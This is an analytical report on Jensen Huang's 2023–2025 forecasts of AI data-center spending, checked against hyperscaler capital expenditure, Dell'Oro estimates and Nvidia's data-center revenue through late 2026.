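# Jensen Huang's forecasts of AI data-center spending, 2023–2025, compared with what was spent

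## What did Jensen Huang forecast, and what did each figure measure?

Jensen Huang co-founded the American chip designer Nvidia in 1993 and ran it until November 12, 2026, when the company announced his resignation as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia became known for its video-game graphics processors (GPUs), which also suit the arithmetic behind AI. Sales to data centers eventually far exceeded the rest of its business, making up $47.5 billion of its $60.9 billion revenue in fiscal 2024. (Nvidia's fiscal years are named for the year in which they end, in late January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023.) Between 2023 and 2025, Huang repeatedly told investors and conference audiences how much money the world would put into data centers. His first figure was $1 trillion and his last was $3–4 trillion. These figures do not all measure the same thing, so they should not be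 read as a single forecast that grew.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers for cloud or internet services. Analysts most often add up the capex of the "big four" hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Accelerated computing means using GPUs or similar chips, instead of general-purpose processors (CPUs), for the most demanding computation. AI infrastructure is Nvidia's term for the chips, networks, buildings and power equipment that train and run AI, though the company has never precisely defined what it includes.

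Two more terms describe Nvidia's own sales rather than the market. Data-center revenue is what Nvidia reports from selling chips, systems and networking for data centers. Order visibility is the sales it says it expects over a stated period, based on purchase orders and customers' plans.

### Three quantities that all come in dollars

A company that buys $10 million of servers every January and scraps each batch after four years has annual spending of $10 million. From the fourth year on, it owns four batches, so its installed base, the total value of the equipment in place at one time, is $40 million at purchase prices. Its cumulative spending over a decade is $100 million.

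If the company doubles its annual spending to $20 million, its installed base grows by only $10 million a year, because each $20 million batch of new servers replaces a $10 million batch of old ones. The base therefore takes four years to double to $80 million. If the company instead keeps spending $10 million a year but uses its servers for six years rather than four, the installed base rises to $60 million with no increase in annual spending.

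Huang's forecasts use all three quantities, and he did not always say when he was moving from one to another.

### 2023 and 2024: forecasts of the installed base

On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2023, Huang put the world's installed base of data-center equipment at $1 trillion, or four years of spending at $250 billion a year. Almost all of it ran on CPUs. He forecast that its owners would replace it with accelerated computing over about ten years.

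That forecast was about the kind of equipment people would buy, and it could have come true even if annual spending had stayed flat for a decade. Replacing $1 trillion of equipment over ten years costs $100 billion a year, and Huang estimated that the world was already spending $250 billion a year.

Huang first included growth in his forecast in February 2024, at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He said the installed base was worth about $1 trillion and that in four or five years there would be "$2 trillion worth of data centers." The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported this as $1 trillion of infrastructure to be built in that time, but that is only the net increase. Total spending would be higher because owners also have to replace equipment that wears out or becomes outdated. Under Huang's four-year rule, a $2 trillion base means that buyers spent about $500 billion a year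 over the preceding four years, twice the rate he started from.

Huang repeated the forecast on the February 21 earnings call. According to Rev's *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2024), he closed the call by predicting "a doubling of the world's data center infrastructure installed base" within five years. He linked the doubling to the switch from general-purpose to accelerated computing and the arrival of generative AI, which he said would represent "an annual market opportunity in the hundreds of billions." This is his clearest statement because it describes both the installed base and the annual market, and the two are consistent.

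On the same call, Huang said that cloud companies had extended the depreciation period of their general-purpose servers, over which they spread the cost in their accounts, from four years to six. He offered this as evidence that new CPUs were no longer worth buying, but it also shows how much his conversion from installed base to annual spending depends on the assumed service life. If equipment stays in service for six years, a $2 trillion base needs only about $330 billion of spending a year, a third less than under the four-year rule.

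On another earnings call, in November 2024, Huang addressed whether customers would soon pause to absorb what they had bought. He expected no pause until they had modernized the first trillion dollars of data centers, and he put the world's data centers at "a couple of trillion dollars" by 2030. This was his Dubai figure with a later date. "A couple" is too vague to show that he had lowered his forecast, but there was no sign through 2024 that he had raised it either.

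### March 2025: a trillion dollars a year

The unit changed in March 2025 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, where Huang showed a chart of annual data-center capex rising from about $250 billion in 2023 to $500 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion by 2028. In Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), he describes the chart as analysts' forecast of capital spending by the world's data centers, including those of cloud companies and enterprises, through 2030. While presenting it, he did not name an analyst firm or say the date 2028 aloud. He endorsed the forecast by repeating his earlier expectation that the data-center build-out would reach a trillion dollars, and said he was "fairly certain" this would happen "very soon."

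Although Huang said "I've said before," the trillion dollars on the chart was a single year's spending. In his 2023 and 2024 statements, it was the value of what the world already owned, or the amount to be added over several years. The figure he quoted had fallen from $2 trillion in Dubai to $1 trillion, but the underlying forecast had risen. If spending grows at a steady rate between the chart's points for 2025 and 2028, the four years add up to about $2.9 trillion. By Huang's own method, that is the installed base at the end of 2028, nearly 50% more than the $2 trillion he had predicted a year earlier for about the same date.

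Expectations rose considerably between early 2024 and early 2025, but Huang adopted the new number from outside analysts.

### August 2025: $3–4 trillion, over some period

The largest figure came from the earnings call of August 27, 2025, where Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave it first. In the transcript, Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), her prepared remarks forecast $3–4 trillion "in AI infrastructure spend by the end of the decade." This could mean that companies will have spent that much in total by 2030, or that they will be spending that much each year by then.

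Huang first used the range when answering CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald, saying that over the next five years Nvidia would "scale into" an AI infrastructure opportunity of $3–4 trillion. This left unclear whether he meant an annual figure or a total, since "scale into" suggests a yearly level to be reached, but the five-year span suggests a cumulative sum.

Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, then asked how the new range fit with Huang's earlier forecast. He recalled Huang talking about roughly $1 trillion by 2028, which he believed covered only computing equipment. (The transcript has "$1 billion," clearly an error.) He reasoned that $3–4 trillion for everything might therefore imply more than $2 trillion for computing. He asked Huang whether that was right, what share Nvidia would get, and whether power or anything else was a bottleneck.

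Huang neither confirmed nor corrected the $2 trillion. He said the top four hyperscalers' capex had doubled in two years to $600 billion a year, a figure that needs checking against the companies' accounts, and that "there's five years between now and the end of the decade." He added that the $600 billion left out companies building on their own premises and cloud providers elsewhere in the world. Since the United States had about 60% of the world's computing, he expected other countries to catch up in line with the size of their economies. He concluded that "$3 trillion to $4 trillion is fairly sensible for the next five years."

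Huang probably meant the range as a five-year total. Five years at $600 billion is $3 trillion, the bottom of the range, and buyers outside the top four account for the rest. If he meant an annual figure, it is hard to see why he mentioned the number of years.

Huang's August forecast is better read as a five-year total, because he was answering a direct question about what the range meant and his arithmetic works only for a total. This reading does make the forecast oddly low, since spending would not have to grow at all for the total to reach $3 trillion, and Kress had said on the same call that she expected annual investment in AI infrastructure to keep growing.

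His answer also gives the best available clue to what "AI infrastructure" includes. He said a one-gigawatt data center costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia's part is about $35 billion. The remaining 30% to 40% has to cover the building, power and cooling, and other suppliers' equipment. If the entire $3–4 trillion went into such sites, all using Nvidia's systems, Nvidia's part would be between $1.8 trillion and $2.8 trillion. Reitzes's guess of $2 trillion or more for computing falls within that range, so the August figure and the trillion he remembered may cover different kinds of spending as well as different periods.

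### November 2025: the word "annual"

On the next earnings call, on November 19, 2025, Kress repeated the range but called it annual. Her prepared remarks in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) refer to "$3 trillion to $4 trillion in annual AI infrastructure build" that the company estimated by the end of the decade. The amount and the deadline were the same as in August, but the figure now measured one year of spending instead of five years, as it had by Huang's arithmetic.

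Kress did not present it as an increase, give a reason for one, or mention the earlier wording. Later in the call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America cited the range without the word "annual" and asked Huang how much of the money would have to come from suppliers lending to their customers. Huang replied that financing was up to the customers. He said hyperscalers could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of capex from their own cash flow, and other countries and industries would raise their own funds. He neither repeated nor corrected the range.

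Kress used the word "annual," while Huang said "for the next five years." Kress may have been stating what Nvidia had meant all along, or she may have chosen the word carelessly. She may also have been passing on a forecast that had grown fivefold in three months, though a finance chief would normally draw attention to that. It is unclear from the calls which explanation is right, so anyone scoring the forecast has to score both versions.

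### What changed after Dubai

Huang made the $2 trillion forecast in Dubai, where he argued that AI infrastructure would not require $7 trillion. The press had reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking as much as that to build the infrastructure for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work. "You can't assume just that you will buy more computers," Data Center Dynamics quotes Huang as saying. He argued that computers would also get faster, so the world would need fewer of them.

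Eighteen months later, Nvidia was forecasting $3–4 trillion in spending. That is about half the $7 trillion Huang had dismissed if it is a five-year total, but if it is an annual rate, spending would pass $7 trillion in about two years.

He gave his main reason at GTC in March 2025, where he said that almost everyone had misjudged how much computation AI would need. He said the requirement was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year," which was about the time of his Dubai speech. He attributed the increase to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In his rough account, such a model produces about ten times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model emits one after another. It must also produce them about ten times faster or the user loses patience, so it needs about 100 times the computation. Training also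 needed more computation, since developers now had models attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers and learn from the results. By August he was saying that reasoning systems needed 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a one-shot answer, possibly more.

Huang's numbers are round, and he sold the computers, but the direction of his argument is sound and consistent with the Dubai principle. In August, Kress said Nvidia's newest systems produced ten times as many tokens per unit of energy as the previous generation. If the work grows a hundredfold and the machines improve tenfold, spending rises. In Dubai, Huang had assumed that the machines would improve faster than the work grew.

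Huang's argument about efficiency also changed, though he drew less attention to this. In Dubai he treated faster chips as a reason to buy fewer of them, but in the 2025 calls he treated efficiency as a reason to buy, because electricity was scarce. A site with one gigawatt of power still has one gigawatt after an upgrade, so a more efficient chip lets its owner sell more output from the same supply. The equipment for a site did not get cheaper. Huang told Nvidia's investors in November that the company's part of a one-gigawatt data center had risen from $20–25 billion with its Hopper chips to about $30 billion with the next generation, Blackwell, and would be higher again with Rubin, its successor. (In August he had said about $35 billion, so these figures are also approximate.) The 2025 argument depends on customers finding buyers for the extra output, an assumption he had not needed in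 Dubai.

### How much of the rise is a change of unit

The last column of the table shows each forecast as spending per year. The conversion uses Huang's four-year rule for the installed-base figures and spreads the August total evenly over the years it covers.

| Date and occasion | Whose words | Amount | Unit | Deadline | As spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, earnings call | Huang | $1 trillion, to be replaced | Installed base | About 2033 | $250 billion |
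| February 2024, Dubai | Huang | $2 trillion | Installed base | 2028 or early 2029 | About $500 billion |
| February 21, 2024, earnings call | Huang | Double the existing $1 trillion | Installed base | Early 2029 | About $500 billion |
| November 2024, earnings call | Huang | "A couple of trillion dollars" | Installed base | 2030 | About $500 billion |
| March 2025, GTC | Analysts' chart, which Huang endorsed | $1 trillion | Annual spending | 2028 | $1 trillion in the final year |
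| August 27, 2025, earnings call | Kress, then Huang | $3–4 trillion | Cumulative spending, on Huang's arithmetic | 2030 | $600–800 billion |
| November 19, 2025, earnings call | Kress | $3–4 trillion | Annual spending | 2030 | $3–4 trillion |

From Dubai to November 2025, the implied spending per year rose sevenfold, from about $500 billion to about $3.5 trillion, the middle of the range. If the August figure was a five-year total, this rise happened in two steps. The first, from $500 billion to about $700 billion, was a 1.4-fold increase in expected spending. The second was a fivefold increase that came entirely from the word "annual." If Nvidia also meant an annual figure in August, the whole sevenfold rise was an increase in expected spending. In that case, the forecast had doubled to $1 trillion a year by GTC and reached 3.5 times that five months later, though for a date two years further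 out.

The factor of 1.4 is rough because the scope changed along with the unit. Huang's early figures covered the equipment in all data centers. His August forecast of $3–4 trillion covers only AI, but it also includes buildings and power. Removing the 30% to 40% of a site's cost that goes to others lowers that forecast to between $350 billion and $560 billion a year, about the same as his Dubai forecast. Adding non-AI data-center equipment would raise it again, by an amount Nvidia has not given.

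## What did the cloud companies spend, and how much of it went to Nvidia?

The big four spent about $154 billion on capex in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. By October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. The table's figures for past years come from the companies' financial reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the guidance for 2026, which is the spending forecasts that companies give investors.

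| Capex, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, January guidance | 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft (calendar years, with finance leases) | 41 | 76 | 118 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total, before rounding | 154 | 250 | 413 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

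Spending rose by 62% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and it would rise another 74% to 79% in 2026 under the October guidance. The companies made most of the increase in their guidance between January and July. After that, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its figure by the same amount because of late "third party capacity deliveries." EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same combined range.

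In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 22% more than in the second, bringing the total for the year to over $515 billion. Their full-year guidance left $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third, so growth would nearly stop. The companies may be cautious, since their January guidance was about $80 billion too low by July.

### What the totals count

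Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its calendar-year figures combine halves of two financial years. Its spending was rising so fast that it spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025 but $118 billion in calendar 2025.

The companies also differ in how they count finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft's headline capex includes the full value of these leases when they begin, Meta's includes only the principal it repays each year, and the figures for Amazon and Alphabet cover cash purchases. Excluding Microsoft's finance leases lowers its 2025 spending to about $83 billion and the total for the big four by 8%, to about $380 billion.

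Capex estimates are larger when they include finance leases and customer prepayments. On that basis, the data company FactSet estimated in July that hyperscaler capex would be near $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The big four's own guidance that month was $720–745 billion, though part of the difference may come from FactSet counting more companies.

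Amazon's figure, by contrast, overstates its data-center spending because it includes warehouses and the rest of the company's delivery network as well as data centers for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Fitzgerald charts AWS separately from Amazon as a whole. The other three companies also buy offices and other property, but they have nothing comparable to Amazon's warehouses.

### Buyers outside the big four

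Oracle, a software company that now builds very large data centers for AI developers, is probably the largest American buyer missing from the total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the 2026 spending of five technology giants at up to $828 billion, which is $88 billion more than the top of the big four's range. The fifth company is presumably Oracle.

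The total also omits specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy GPUs and rent them out, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It leaves out governments too. On the August 2025 earnings call, Kress said she expected Nvidia to earn over $20 billion from national AI projects that fiscal year, more than double the year before. Nor does the total include ordinary firms that run their own servers, whose equipment made up much of the trillion-dollar installed base that Huang first talked about.

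Dell'Oro Group, a market-research firm, tries to count all of these. It put worldwide data-center capex at $455 billion in 2024, up 51% from 2023, which implies about $300 billion that year. The chart Huang showed at GTC had about $250 billion for 2023, so even the 2023 total depends on the definition used. The big four's capex was equal to about half of Dell'Oro's worldwide total in 2023 and 55% in 2024.

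In August 2025, Kress said companies "from the cloud to enterprises" were on track to invest $600 billion in data-center infrastructure and computing that year. This was probably too low. The big four's $413 billion would be 69% of it, a big jump from 55% the year before, and they were spending faster in the autumn than when she spoke. If their share had stayed at 55%, the worldwide total would have been about $750 billion, so a range of $600–750 billion is safer than either figure.

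Worldwide capex totals can also count the same equipment twice. When a specialist cloud buys GPUs and leases the finished data center to Microsoft, both companies can include the equipment in their capex. A research firm can try to remove the overlap, but simply adding up company reports leaves it in.

### Nvidia's data-center revenue

Nvidia's data-center revenue quadrupled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, from $47.5 billion to $193.7 billion.

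| Data-center revenue, $ billions | Quarter to late April | Quarter to late July | Quarter to late October | Quarter to late January | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 47.5 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 30.8 | 35.6 | 115.2 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 193.7 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 75.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 | | 271.8 so far |

Nvidia's data-center revenue grew fastest at the start of this period. In the last quarter of fiscal 2024, it was five times that of a year earlier, according to the company's February 2024 results. Annual data-center revenue then rose 142% in fiscal 2025 and 68% in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's February 2025 and February 2026 results.

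Growth was weakest in the quarter to July 2025, when revenue rose only 5% from the previous quarter, according to Nvidia's August 2025 results. This was partly because sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, fell by $4 billion. Growth recovered to 25% the next quarter, Nvidia reported in November 2025.

Growth sped up again in fiscal 2027. Revenue was 92% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, according to Nvidia's May 2026 results, then 117% higher in the second and 110% higher in the third. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the third quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026. That is nearly as much as its data-center revenue for all of fiscal 2025.

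Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If its other businesses again bring in about $8 billion, data-center revenue for the full fiscal year will be near $394 billion, twice that of fiscal 2026. That quarter has an extra week, which slightly inflates the increase.

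### Nvidia's revenue as a share of capex

The next table compares each Nvidia fiscal year with the calendar year it mostly covers. The 2026 row compares Nvidia's first three fiscal quarters, which end in late October, with the big four's capex through September.

| Calendar year | Nvidia data-center revenue, $ billions | Big-four capex, $ billions | Ratio | Worldwide capex, $ billions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
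| 2023 | 47.5 | 154 | 31% | About 300 | 16% |
| 2024 | 115.2 | 250 | 46% | 455 | 25% |
| 2025 | 193.7 | 413 | 47% | 600–750 | 26–32% |
| 2026, three quarters | 271.8 | 515 | 53% | | |

The 53% figure for 2026 is Nvidia's revenue from all its customers divided by the capex of the big four alone, so it isn't the share of their capex that went to Nvidia. If CoreWeave bought more GPUs, the ratio would rise even if Amazon and Microsoft bought no more. It isn't Nvidia's share of the chip market either, because capex also pays for land, buildings and power equipment.

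Since May 2026 Nvidia has split its data-center revenue in a way that gives a closer estimate of what the cloud companies pay it. "Hyperscale" revenue comes from public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the rest comes from AI clouds, industry and enterprises. Estrada reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...* (2026) that hyperscale customers provided $49 billion of the $89 billion in data-center revenue in the July 2026 quarter. In the October quarter they provided $60.1 billion, and the other group provided $47.5 billion.

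Hyperscale revenue in the October quarter was about 29% of the big four's capex. Even this figure probably overstates what the four pay Nvidia directly, because the hyperscale category includes other large clouds and internet companies. But the figure leaves out the Nvidia chips they rent from specialist clouds, so their total use of Nvidia equipment could be higher.

The overall ratio is still rising, entirely because of customers outside the hyperscale group. Nvidia's total data-center revenue went from 45% of big-four capex in the October 2025 quarter to 51% a year later. Revenue from the non-hyperscale group grew 195% over that year, which means it was about $16 billion in the October 2025 quarter and hyperscale revenue was about $35 billion. Hyperscale revenue was then 31% of the big four's capex of about $114 billion, and its share was slightly lower a year later.

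The quarterly ratios are imprecise because of timing. Nvidia's quarters end almost four weeks after calendar quarters, and it can record a sale before the customer has paid, so some of its revenue appears before the matching cash capex. Nvidia's August 2026 results show that customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from $38.5 billion in January. A difference of two percentage points in a single quarter therefore means little, but the rise from 31% to 47% between 2023 and 2025 is too large for timing to explain.

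### The cost of a gigawatt

In August 2025, Huang estimated that Nvidia receives about $35 billion of the $50–60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, or 58% to 70%. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 was only 26% to 32% of worldwide data-center capex.

Both can be right, because Huang was describing a new site filled with Nvidia's systems. Worldwide capex also pays for ordinary CPU servers, storage, sites that use other AI chips (such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and buildings that will not receive their chips until a later year. It also includes spending in China, which provided only a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the July 2025 quarter. Huang thought China would have been worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could have sold competitive products there.

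If Nvidia receives 58% to 70% of the cost of such sites, as he estimated, its $193.7 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 corresponds to about $277–332 billion of spending on them, or between 37% and 55% of all data-center capex in 2025. At $35 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt, those sales would equip about 5.5 gigawatts of data centers, and sales in the October 2026 quarter alone would equip three.

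These figures depend heavily on the $35 billion, which Huang gave without a breakdown. If the total cost of the site stayed the same, his later figure of about $30 billion for the Blackwell generation would reduce Nvidia's share to 50–60%, and the corresponding spending would be $323–387 billion.

### Were the big four spending $600 billion a year?

The big four spent $413 billion in 2025, so the $600 billion a year that Huang gave for them on the August 2025 call was about 45% too high. It was also above their pace at the time, since they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when he was speaking, or $456 billion at an annual rate. By Fitzgerald's figures, they first passed a rate of $600 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, when they spent about $172 billion.

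The two-year doubling he described was wrong as well, but in the opposite direction. The big four's capex rose 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2025.

Huang's two numbers fit the wider group that Kress described earlier on the call. She said the group's $600 billion was "nearly doubling in two years," which implies a little over $300 billion in 2023, close to Dell'Oro's worldwide figure. Huang most likely took her number and applied it to the wrong group. He did so in his answers to both Muse and Reitzes, so he did not simply misspeak.

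The mistake affects his case for $3–4 trillion over five years, because he added buyers outside the top four to the $600 billion. By Kress's definition, that figure already included many of them. Spending $600 billion a year would still total $3 trillion by 2030, but most of the additional $1 trillion needed to reach $4 trillion would have to come from growth.

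## Which of the nearer forecasts came true?

Huang's forecasts of how much the world would spend on data centers are coming true a year or more early. His forecast that accelerated computing would replace the world's CPU data centers has not come true so far, because buyers have added GPUs but kept buying CPU servers.

### The installed base would double to $2 trillion

Huang's Dubai forecast set a deadline of early 2028 or early 2029. Under his four-year rule, it comes true if worldwide capex over the previous four years passes $2 trillion by then.

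Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surged 51 Percent to $455 Billion in 2024* (2025) implies spending of about $300 billion in 2023. Dell'Oro's *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026) implies about $715 billion in 2025, and forecast that 2026 spending would pass $1 trillion. The totals below use Huang's figure of $250 billion a year for 2022 and earlier.

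| Year | Worldwide capex, $ billions | Last four years, $ trillions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 455 | 1.26 |
| 2025 | 715 | 1.72 |
| 2026 (forecast) | Over 1,000 | Over 2.47 |

The installed base therefore passed $2 trillion around the middle of 2026, at least a year and a half before Huang's deadline. This conclusion depends little on the forecast for the rest of the year, because 2026 spending only had to reach about $530 billion for the base to pass $2 trillion, and the big four alone had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

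The result also holds under other assumptions. Dell'Oro probably counts more kinds of spending than Huang's GTC chart, whose 2023 total was about a sixth lower. Scaling Dell'Oro's figures down to match the chart still gives an installed base of $2.05 trillion at the end of 2026. If equipment lasts six years instead of four, the starting base was about $1.5 trillion and will have doubled by about the end of 2026.

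Some of the growth comes from higher prices. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026) reported that memory and storage prices had substantially raised the cost of servers. Dollar spending, which is what Huang forecast, has therefore grown more than the amount of equipment.

### Accelerated computing would replace CPU data centers

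If companies were replacing CPU servers with accelerated servers, purchases of CPU servers would fall as purchases of accelerated ones rose, but purchases of both would rise if companies were adding accelerated servers to what they had.

Demand for both accelerated and general-purpose servers grew. Worldwide spending on accelerated servers was 76% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Dell'Oro data reported by Converge Digest. The big four were also expanding their CPU capacity at the time. In its March 2026 release, Dell'Oro described a "surge in general-purpose server demand," and in June it said hyperscalers were buying more of these servers for their public clouds, AI agents and storage.

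Spending alone could be misleading, because Dell'Oro expected the average price of a general-purpose server to rise by a high double-digit percentage in 2026. Server sales reached $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 52% from a year earlier, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC in Gibson's *Server revenue hits new record high* (2026). Telecompaper's *Global server spend up 52% to record USD 166 bln in Q2* attributes the growth to higher shipments and to higher prices for both accelerated and other servers.

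Shipment data from Taiwan give better evidence that companies wanted more CPU servers. According to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026), large American cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. DIGITIMES found that AI agents were shifting these companies' purchases from accelerated servers toward CPU servers for computing and storage. Shortages of CPUs, memory and other parts held back shipments across the industry. Huang had expected AI to move work off CPUs, but agents also create work for CPUs by running ordinary programs and searching ordinary files. Nvidia now sells a CPU for this purpose, Vera, which its May 2026 results describe as the first processor built specifically for AI agents.

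The totals also show that most of the new spending went beyond replacing existing equipment. The world spent roughly $715 billion in 2025, and renewing the original installed base would have taken only $250 billion of that. Even if all $250 billion had gone to replacing old CPU servers with accelerated ones, almost two-thirds of the year's spending would have been additional. The true share is probably higher, because Huang argued that accelerated computing does the same work for less. On the February 2024 call, he said it could improve the cost of data processing "by 20 to 1," according to Rev's transcript. At that ratio, $5 million of accelerated equipment could do the work of $100 million of CPU servers.

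Some replacement did happen. Huang said on the same call that recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and products people see, used to run on CPUs and were moving to GPUs. On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he gave Meta's advertising model as an example. Kress said on that call that moving hyperscalers' existing work to accelerated computing and generative AI would provide about half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity, so even Nvidia expected much of its growth to come from new work.

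Huang argued that cloud companies were keeping CPU servers for six years instead of four because new ones offered too little gain. That argument has also held up poorly. In 2025 the big four were buying the latest Intel and AMD processors, and CPUs of their own design, so that fewer machines could do the same work. The new chips were evidently good enough to justify replacing old ones.

Longer depreciation also lowers a company's annual expenses on paper. A $12 million server purchase is a $3 million expense each year over four years, but only $2 million over six, so the change alone cannot show what companies thought of new CPUs. Huang may have been right that CPUs were improving more slowly, but a company that keeps its servers two years longer is also delaying their replacement.

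His forecast runs to about 2033. Accelerated servers could still take over most existing work by then, but only if the trend in CPU server purchases reverses.

### Customers would not pause

In November 2024 Huang said he expected no pause in spending until customers had modernized the first trillion dollars' worth of data centers. A pause would show up as a quarter-over-quarter fall in Nvidia's data-center revenue or a year-over-year fall in worldwide capex.

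Neither has happened. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose every quarter, from $30.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024 to $107.6 billion eight quarters later. Growth was slowest in the quarter to July 2025, when revenue rose 5% and slightly missed analysts' forecasts. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia beats forecasts, but weaker data center sales drag down stock* (2025). Worldwide capex that quarter was still 43% higher than a year earlier.

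In the next quarter, worldwide capex grew 59%, its eighth straight quarter of double-digit growth, Converge Digest reported. The big four's capex then rose from about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to over $210 billion in the third. Worldwide server sales did fall slightly, from $125.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to about $123 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but they rose 36% in the second, according to IDC.

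Huang did not say how to tell when the first trillion dollars had been modernized. The world has spent well over $1 trillion on data centers since he spoke, but much of it did not replace older equipment. A pause in 2027 could therefore fit his forecast or contradict it, depending on whether one counts all spending or only replacements.

In June 2026, Dell'Oro thought customers might be buying early to avoid price increases. If so, they moved some spending forward from later quarters, which is one reason to expect weaker growth.

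### Annual spending would reach $1 trillion by 2028

Spending had to grow about 26% a year to get from the GTC chart's $500 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2028. The forecast comes true if worldwide capex reaches $1 trillion in any calendar year up to 2028.

Worldwide data-center spending will probably pass $1 trillion in 2026. Dell'Oro forecast in March that it would grow by more than 50% this year, which would take it to at least $1.07 trillion.

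Cloud companies' spending supports this. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will together spend more than $886.7 billion on capex in 2026. Some of that is for warehouses, offices and other property. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* cites Dell'Oro's estimates that in 2025 the big four spent over $340 billion on data centers, or 82% of their total capex, and the top hyperscalers together spent over $420 billion. If the same 82% applies to TrendForce's nine companies, they will spend about $730 billion on data centers in 2026. If other buyers also spend roughly $295 billion, as they did in 2025, the total will be about $1.02 trillion.

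On the chart's apparently narrower measure, however, Dell'Oro's 2026 forecast is only about $830–890 billion. Spending would need to grow another 12% to 20% in 2027 to reach $1 trillion that year, which would still be a year earlier than Huang forecast.

The big four will not reach $1 trillion on their own in 2026. Their October guidance was $720–740 billion, so their spending would need to grow 35% to 39% to reach $1 trillion in 2027, or 16% to 18% a year to reach it in 2028.

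### Nvidia's order visibility

In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia could see $500 billion in sales of its Blackwell and Rubin chips through the end of 2026. In March 2026 he raised this to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Both totals start at the beginning of 2025, so the second adds at least $500 billion for one more year. Each forecast comes true if Nvidia's revenue from these chips reaches the stated amount by its deadline.

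Nvidia's data-center revenue from late January 2025 to late October 2026 was $465.5 billion. The company's guidance implies about $122 billion more in the quarter that ends in January 2027, and about two-thirds of that quarter falls in 2026. Adding that share would bring the total at the end of December 2026 to about $549 billion.

That total includes older chips, mainly the Hopper generation, so the first forecast was wrong if they brought in more than $49 billion, which they probably did not. Kress said on the call for the October 2025 quarter that Hopper revenue had fallen to about $2 billion that quarter. Even if older chips had provided half of data-center revenue in the previous two quarters, they would have brought in only about $40 billion.

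A larger uncertainty is whether the $500 billion includes networking equipment. It probably does, since Nvidia sells Blackwell and Rubin as complete systems that include networking. Networking was about a fifth of data-center revenue in the April 2026 quarter, and leaving it out would reduce the December total to roughly $450 billion, below the forecast.

The forecast was also less risky than its size suggests, because by the time Huang announced it, Nvidia had already earned up to $131 billion of the total, and customers had ordered or planned much of the rest. It still depended on Rubin arriving on time. Kress had said production would increase in the second half of 2026, and the new systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

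Reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 would take about $451 billion more in that year, or $113 billion a quarter. Nvidia expects to earn roughly that much from data centers in the current quarter, after adjusting for that quarter's extra week, so the forecast would come true, or very nearly, without further growth.

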